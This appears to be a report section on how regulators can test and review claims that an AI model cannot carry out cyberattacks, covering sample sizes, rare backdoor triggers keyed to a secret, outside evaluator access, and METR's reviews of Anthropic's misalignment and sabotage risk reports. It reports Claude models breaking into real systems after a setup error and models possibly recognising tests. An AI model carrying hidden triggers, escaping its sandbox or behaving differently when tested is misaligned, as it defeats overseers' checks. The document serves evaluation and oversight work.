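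Other methods stop testing early once the estimated score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one such tool from AISI, which cut between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs in nine trial settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions. But a precise estimate may not show whether the rate is below a limit. If the tool stops when its range of plausible rates is less than 5 percentage points wide, it may not distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 4 percent.

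Pilditch therefore makes the tool more cautious when the measured success rate is below 1 percent, by treating the range as five times as wide as it is. This gives rare successes more time to appear. The lowest score in the nine main trials was about 5 percent, so they did not test this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. A developer who uses the tool for an inability argument still has to check the final result against the limit.

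### Attackers who try more than once

A limit of 1 percent sounds strict, but a criminal may be able to try again. With a success rate p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

At 1 percent per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

The regulator should therefore start from the acceptable chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in all the attempts they could make. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent chance over 100 attempts. The limit per attempt is then 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05 percent, and the evaluators need 5,841 failures to show that the model is below it. That is about 58 test attempts for each attempt by the attacker. If an attacker can make thousands of attempts on a private copy of some software, the evaluators may be unable to test enough.

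The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model may be almost certain to fail with most prompts and succeed fairly often with a few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to measure this variation. For each prompt, evaluators sample many answers and record the fraction that show the dangerous behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest fractions. The 99th percentile is roughly the highest fraction to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the highest among 10,000. Evaluators can track how the highest fractions grow with the number of prompts and, if the trend continues, forecast the risk at a larger scale than they tested.

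### Rare triggers

Some dangerous behaviour might appear only after a specific trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a model whose trigger appears in a fraction ε of test prompts but more often in real ones. A black-box evaluator, who sees only the model's answers, needs about ln(1/η) ÷ ε random prompts to have a 1 − η chance of meeting the trigger at least once. If the trigger appears in 0.1 percent of test prompts, a 95 percent chance requires about 2,996 prompts, almost the same number as in the table above.

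With fewer prompts, no statistical method can make up for the missing information. The chance that m prompts all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, a safe model and a model with the trigger give the same answers, so the evaluator can only guess between them. Their real-world risks differ by at least δL, where L is the extra harm done by a triggered answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong guess is off by at least half that difference, and the evaluator guesses wrong at least half the time. The average error is therefore at least

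(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose L is 1 and the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test prompts but in half of real prompts. After 1,000 test prompts, any estimate of the harm rate is still wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because each new prompt still has only a chance ε of being a trigger. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger could depend on a secret key. Someone with the key could set it off every time, but evaluators without the key would have practically no chance of finding it. These results concern the worst possible model and don't show that any real model has such a trigger. A developer who needs to rule one out has to add other evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings.

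Even without a deliberate trigger, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence takes nearly 300,000 test answers, none of them harmful. Kaur shows that a better test can greatly reduce that number. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine. To get the same evidence from a fixed set of prompts, evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers, if a dangerous model answered 0.1 percent of prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.05 percent.

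How much a failed attempt proves depends on the experts' success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. If they also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, one failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur notes that almost no developers report how often their tests detect the capability.

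### Whole families of tasks

A developer usually wants to make a claim about all tasks of some kind, such as attacks on any ordinary hospital. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited number of tests can support such a claim. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

Evaluators can often use one set of tests to estimate a model's average success rate in many settings. Suppose hospital networks contain old and new machines, and an old machine is equally hard to attack in every hospital. Old machines make up 20 percent of some networks and 80 percent of others. Evaluators can test equal numbers of old and new machines, then reweight the results to match each hospital's mix. If the model breaks into 10 percent of old machines and 2 percent of new ones, its average in a hospital with 80 percent old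 machines is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent.

Reweighting makes the estimate less certain when a hospital differs greatly from the test mix. If a hospital has a share pᵢ of machine type i and the test has a share qᵢ, the penalty is

Σ (pᵢ² ÷ qᵢ) − 1.

Wu and colleagues choose the test mix that minimizes the largest penalty, and call that minimum the χ²-radius, V. The required number of tests is roughly proportional to (1 + V) × log m, where m is the number of settings. In this example V is 0.8² ÷ 0.5 + 0.2² ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.36, so apart from the logarithm, the evaluators need about a third more tests than for one hospital. If 20 settings had nothing in common, V would be 19, and testing them together would take no fewer tests than testing them separately.

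A claim that a model never does something, or does it on at most a few inputs, is much harder to prove. For example, two models might each accept about a trillion (2⁴⁰) different inputs. One never gives a dangerous answer, and the other gives one only for a block of 999 neighbouring inputs at an unknown location. An evaluator who runs 275 million tests has at most a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the block. If every test misses it, the models look identical, and any estimate of the number of dangerous inputs will be off by more than 499 for at least one of them. If the evaluator is equally likely to be testing either model, the estimate will be that far off at least 3 times in 8.

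Wu and colleagues prove that this holds for any black-box test, including one that chooses each input after seeing earlier answers. Limiting the model's complexity doesn't help either, because even a very simple program can contain the hidden block. It only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

The evaluator could still show that the average rate of dangerous answers is low, since 999 in a trillion is tiny. But an attacker who finds the block can use it every time. To support a stronger claim, the evaluator must know of some structure that connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. For example, parity functions check whether a chosen group of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one would pass ten random tests only about once in 1,000 tries. Nobody has shown that dangerous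 abilities in large AI models have this kind of structure.

### What a small doubt does to a very low bound

Suppose evaluators are 95 percent sure that a model's success rate is at most 0.01 percent. Their remaining 5 percent of doubt matters much more than the bound, so they can't treat 0.01 percent as the model's success rate.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for safety software. They looked at the probability that the software fails when a plant needs it, which corresponds here to the probability that a harmful attempt succeeds. An expert has doubt x that the rate is below y, and says nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and it is 1 with probability x. The expected rate is then

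(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this gives 0.050095, or about 5 percent, which is about 500 times the bound. Lowering y to zero would only reduce the result to 0.05.

The question came up when British regulators licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The designers wanted to claim that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. After reviewing the whole plant, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that being fairly confident in the stronger figure let them treat the weaker one as certain. By the formula, that would have required 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger figure.

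Successful tests can reduce the doubt quickly, because a system that always failed would not pass even one. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst case for an expert who begins 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below 0.05 percent:

| Tests passed without a failure | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% |
| 10 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.088% |
| 100 | 0.069% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% |

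The worst-case figure never falls below the original 0.05 percent unless the expert believes the software might be perfect. If the expert gives perfection a 50 percent chance, the worst case after 1,000 tests is 0.019 percent. That belief could be reasonable for a simple program whose designers have formally checked it, but it would be hard to defend for a large AI model.

The table applies only if the tests represent real use and the evaluators can recognise every failure. If the 5 percent doubt is about the test itself, passing it again doesn't help, because a bad test would give the same result. The evaluators could instead look for separate evidence about how high the failure rate could be. If the rate could not exceed 10 percent even if the test were wrong, the worst-case expected rate would fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

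The formula gives the risk of one attempt, and the evaluator cannot apply it separately to each attempt in a series. In the worst case above, there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is only 0.01 percent, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 6 percent. Treating 5 percent as the rate for each attempt would give 99 percent instead.

### What more attempts cannot fix

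All the sample sizes above assume independent attempts. Suppose evaluators make 300 attempts, 25 on each of 12 networks. If the model fails on a network once, it is more likely to fail there again, so the later attempts add less information. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 300 attempts are worth about 88. The upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 3.3 percent. If every attempt on a network had the same outcome, the evaluators would really have 12 results and a bound of 22 percent. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a model of the dependence itself where it matters.

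Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one attempt. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. From this, evaluators can estimate that 0.3 to 3.1 percent of such prompts would produce a harmful answer in five samples, but the share of answers that would be harmful is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were.

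Independence matters more as the number of tests increases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In the cases that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines, assuming independence is conservative after a few tests but becomes increasingly optimistic after many. A developer who has run thousands of tests to prove a very low rate therefore needs particularly good evidence that the tests were independent.

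Unrepresentative tasks cause a different error. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that if a model answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. If a model fails 10,000 times against test networks that all have up-to-date software, evaluators can estimate very precisely how often it would succeed against such networks, but they learn almost nothing about its chances against a hospital that still uses an old operating system.

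Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the tests match real attacks. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to find that out, and Kaur knows of none.

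Weak elicitation has the same effect, because thousands of failures with a poor prompt only show how rarely the model succeeds with that prompt.

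## Reviewing an AI developer's submission and deciding on it

The American and European rules described earlier do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an AI model. The best examples of outside review therefore come from evaluators such as METR, which work by agreement with the developers.

### What the developer should hand over

A reviewer needs a testable claim with a stated limit and a list of the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, the developer should say whether it makes the model look more or less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. The reviewer also needs a record of every run the developer started, including those it excluded, and enough access to check a sample of the runs.

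Even a developer that wants to disclose everything may not have complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of runs) and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

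### Three levels of access

The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They describe the assurance each level gives in general terms, so the claims in the last column are an interpretation.

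| Level | Access to the model | Information | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, including versions without refusals or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | The model can do a dangerous task, or basic tests found no obvious danger |
| 2 | Also extra training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Also detailed test methods and settings | An attacker who can prompt and retrain the model would stay below the limit |
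| 3 | Also the model's internal calculations and full control of the extra training | Also full internal reports and transcripts | The developer's own results are sound, and a search inside the model found no hidden ability |

One successful attack disproves an inability claim at any level of access. A failure is stronger evidence of inability when the evaluator has deeper access, because the evaluator can rule out more explanations for it. For example, an evaluator at level 2 can retrain the model on hacking tasks and see whether it still fails.

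The probabilities at level 2 can also save a lot of sampling. Suppose a dangerous answer is a short, known piece of text that the model produces once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only finished answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while one who sees the probabilities can calculate how often it occurs directly.

Charnock and colleagues think level 1 may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and level 2 may suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. They suggest level 3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They considered level 2 clearly feasible for companies, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full internal access on a closed model.

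Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. That is enough time to find obvious problems, but rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

A company does not have to choose the same level for everything. To check why a developer excluded certain runs, a reviewer needs the transcripts from level 3 but not the model's internal calculations. Sharing the transcripts without the calculations would suit many reviews of inability claims, since the reviewer can check the evidence while the developer reveals less of the model's design.

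A reviewer also needs the freedom to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly as it does for its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish.

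Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. But the company still decides which evaluators get access, while a bank cannot turn its examiners away in the same way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation.

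### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low for its models as of July. Its argument consists of eight claims, which in plain language are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they could use without anyone noticing.
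2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
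7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

If the third claim is wrong, the argument depends mainly on the first claim and the sixth, which is rather weak. Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

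In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company had announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but none altered its conclusions.

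Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

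A reviewer can agree with a submission's conclusion and still reject its method. A house with a dead battery in its smoke detector is probably not on fire, but the detector's silence is no reason to think so. NRC staff make the same distinction when they reject a poorly justified bounding analysis without deciding that the plant is dangerous. This distinction matters most for the next model. If the risk is low mainly because current models cannot do enough harm, the conclusion may stop being true as soon as a more capable model arrives, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the change.

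METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic argument. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

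In its March review of the sabotage risk from the same model, METR (2026) also relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. A regulator who has to decide before release cannot use such evidence, so the quality of the developer's own method matters much more.

METR had far more access for its next review, with four of its researchers spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, on the grounds that it was proprietary. METR could examine that evidence, but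 everyone else has to take METR's word for what it showed.

### What safety engineers think of AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue from the viewpoint of safety engineering that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power and aviation without enough of the method. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release. The argument in them is that a model is safe because the developer has tested it and found nothing seriously wrong.

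Feakins and colleagues compare this with an aircraft, which is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development. A test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence that it is safe. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made.

Feakins and colleagues also found a claim in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template that is backed directly by evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. They object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is meant to fit one system in one setting. Clymer and colleagues also suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence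 has already considered and rejected risk cases.

The central criticism is fair, and a reviewer can act on it by asking about decisions made long before the test. These include whether the developer trained the model on hacking exercises, whether it removed material about weapons from the training data, and whether anyone checked that the removal worked. But nobody can yet calculate what a large AI model will be able to do from how it was trained, the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear. Good training records can help a reviewer decide where to look, but an inability claim still depends mostly on tests.

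### A submission with 300 failed runs

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public for a year without special safeguards against hacking. It reports that the model failed in all 300 test attacks on simulated company networks, and claims that the model "cannot complete such an attack". No number of failures can prove that, so the regulator instead requires the developer to show with 95 percent confidence that the model would succeed in fewer than 5 percent of attacks on ordinary company networks.

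The reviewer then lists the main choices in the test. All the details are invented.

| Choice | Effect on the evidence | On the safe side? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed refusals and filters | Raises the score | Yes |
| No security team watched the networks | Raises the score | Yes |
| The networks were better protected than most, which the developer calls "conservative" | Lowers the score | No |
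| Every run started outside the network without a password | Lowers the score | No |
| Each run could use 10 million tokens | Lowers the score | No |
| The runs were spread over only 20 networks, 15 on each | Makes the result look more certain than it is | No |
| The developer excluded 24 other runs because of technical faults | Unknown | Not until the reviewer has read the transcripts |

The submission fails the first nuclear condition, which requires the analysis to consider every relevant way harm could occur. Real attackers also steal passwords and trick employees, and many companies run old software. The developer can fix much of this by starting each run inside the network with an ordinary employee's password. The result is then an upper bound for every route that gives an attacker no more access than that. The developer should also use networks with ordinary defences and some old software.

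The second condition, that the assumed frequency is high enough, applies here to the success rate. If the runs were independent, 300 failures would put the upper bound on that rate at 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same network, the bound would be 2.4 percent. If every run on a network had the same outcome, the developer would effectively have only 20 results, and the bound would be 14 percent, nearly three times the limit.

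The developer could have avoided this without any extra runs. If it had made five runs on each of 60 networks and every run had failed, the bound would be 4.9 percent no matter how similar the runs on each network were. The developer also has to raise the token budget until the score stops rising.

The reviewer should check the excluded runs separately. If all 24 had been successes, the success rate would be 24 out of 324, or 7 percent. The transcripts show that 21 of the runs crashed before the model had done anything, so the developer was right to exclude those. The other three crashed after the model had obtained an administrator's password. The reviewer should count these three as successes until the developer repeats them.

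**Fitness for the decision.** The developer tested the model with its safeguards removed, which suits its request to release the model without them, so this part of the evaluation passes. But the developer also plans to let customers retrain the model, and it tested only the original. It can either test a retrained version as well or leave the retraining service out of its request.

Under the proximity rule, the developer needs a stronger argument about omissions the closer the result is to the limit. The reported result is 1 percent against a limit of 5 percent, but with three successes and a correlation of 0.1, the bound rises to about 4 percent. That leaves about 1 percentage point for all the routes the test left out combined, and the developer has no figure for any of them.

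Suppose the transcripts also show that the model usually got stuck at stage three of a ten-stage attack but twice reached stage nine. The reviewer should treat those two runs as a warning, because one OpenAI model failed every attempt on AISI's hardened network and its successors never failed.

Finally, the reviewer checks whether a pessimistic assumption has distorted a comparison. The developer says its new model is no more dangerous than the previous one because both failed every run, but two very different models can both score zero on networks this well protected. A reactor analysis that assumes the backup system always fails hides changes in the same way. On deliberately weak networks, the old model might succeed 10 percent of the time and the new one 60 percent. The developer should add some of these networks and report how many stages each model completed.

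### Five possible decisions

The regulator could accept the claim if the developer made all these repairs and the result stayed below the limit. Further study could not then change the decision and would only delay the benefits.

The regulator could **accept the claim for a narrower use** if the gaps concern uses the developer can give up. For example, the developer could drop the retraining service, or offer the model only to security companies whose identity it has checked. The restriction has to work in practice. A cap of 10 million tokens per customer would match the test budget, but a criminal could get around it by opening ten accounts.

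**Asking for a finer analysis** makes sense when the missing evidence is practical to obtain and could change the answer. This is the best response to the current submission. The developer already has the model and the testing software, and mainly needs more varied networks and larger budgets.

If a better test would take too long or might still be inconclusive, the regulator can **treat the limit as crossed**. The developer then has to apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Let q be the chance that the model is over the limit, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

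q × H > C.

If there is a 10 percent chance of $500 million in harm that safeguards would prevent, the safeguards have an expected benefit of $50 million. They cost $20 million, so the developer should not wait for certainty before adding them.

Anthropic took this approach in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution, including filters for weapons-related requests and better security against theft of the model's weights.

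OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

Both companies released their products on time and avoided having to argue that their models lacked the capability, which they could not have shown. Treating the limit as crossed protects people only if the safeguards work, so the reviewer has to examine them as critically as the capability test, for instance by asking how often expert attackers get past the filters.

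The regulator should refuse if the result is clearly above the limit and no safeguard would bring the risk down, or if the developer will not let the reviewer see the excluded runs. The case for refusal is strongest when the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because the developer cannot undo publication.

### How long an acceptance should last

How long a result stays below the limit depends on how fast users' prompts and tools improve. Let M be the limit divided by the result, and d the time in which such improvements double the model's success rate. The result reaches the limit after

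d × log₂(M).

Suppose d is four months. The improved test on 60 networks gave a bound of 4.9 percent, which would support an acceptance of less than a week. For an acceptance to last six months, the bound at release has to be below 1.8 percent, which requires testing 168 different networks without a success. For it to last the full year that the developer wants, the bound has to be below 0.625 percent, which requires 478. One run on each network is enough, so 168 well-chosen runs can support a stronger claim than the original 300.

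The value of d is a forecast, and the regulator should choose a short d if the evidence is poor. A yearly or five-yearly review, which suits a reactor, would be too infrequent for most advanced models. The review itself can also take too long. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared more than three months later.

An acceptance can also depend on the model's abilities instead of a fixed date. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its pilot report that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves the developer from writing a new case for every small update, but it works only if somebody tests each new model to check that it is still within the scope.

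Some events should reopen the decision before it expires:

- The developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets customers use much more computing.
- Someone finds a method that gets far better results from this model or a similar one.
- The model causes or nearly causes the kind of harm that the claim ruled out.
- The developer or a reviewer finds an error in the evidence, such as a set of missing transcripts.

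The developer should have to report these events promptly. The regulator can require temporary safeguards while it reconsiders the case, so that a slow review does not leave the public exposed.

### Whether strict rules would block useful systems

A strict acceptance rule can block a safe model. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.5 percent, a tenth of the limit. If the rate doubles every four months, it will still be below the limit after a year, at 4 percent. Yet the model has only a 9 percent chance of recording no successes on 478 networks. People who could have used it to repair their software or check their networks would have to wait, even though the only evidence against it was one or two successes in a very demanding test.

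The rule can also favour large companies, which can afford many test networks and long negotiations with reviewers. A developer that cannot meet the rule may test less if the law lets it release the model anyway.

A larger test that allows a few successes is less likely to fail a safe model. Computing need not be the main obstacle. AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 each, so 1,000 runs would cost $168,000. Building hundreds of realistic networks would cost more, but developers could share the networks if they kept them out of their training data.

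A regulator need not refuse a submission because the developer failed to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were both released to the public after their developers could not rule out such an ability. A developer in that position has to make an argument about its safeguards instead. That requirement is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and much less severe than the halt in development that Barnett and Thiergart propose.

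This reply is less convincing for models with open weights, because their safeguards are easy to remove. A strict rule would keep some harmless and useful open-weight models from the public. A regulator could reduce this loss by first letting the developer offer the model through its own website, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model. The regulator could then use evidence from that period to decide whether to allow the release of the weights.
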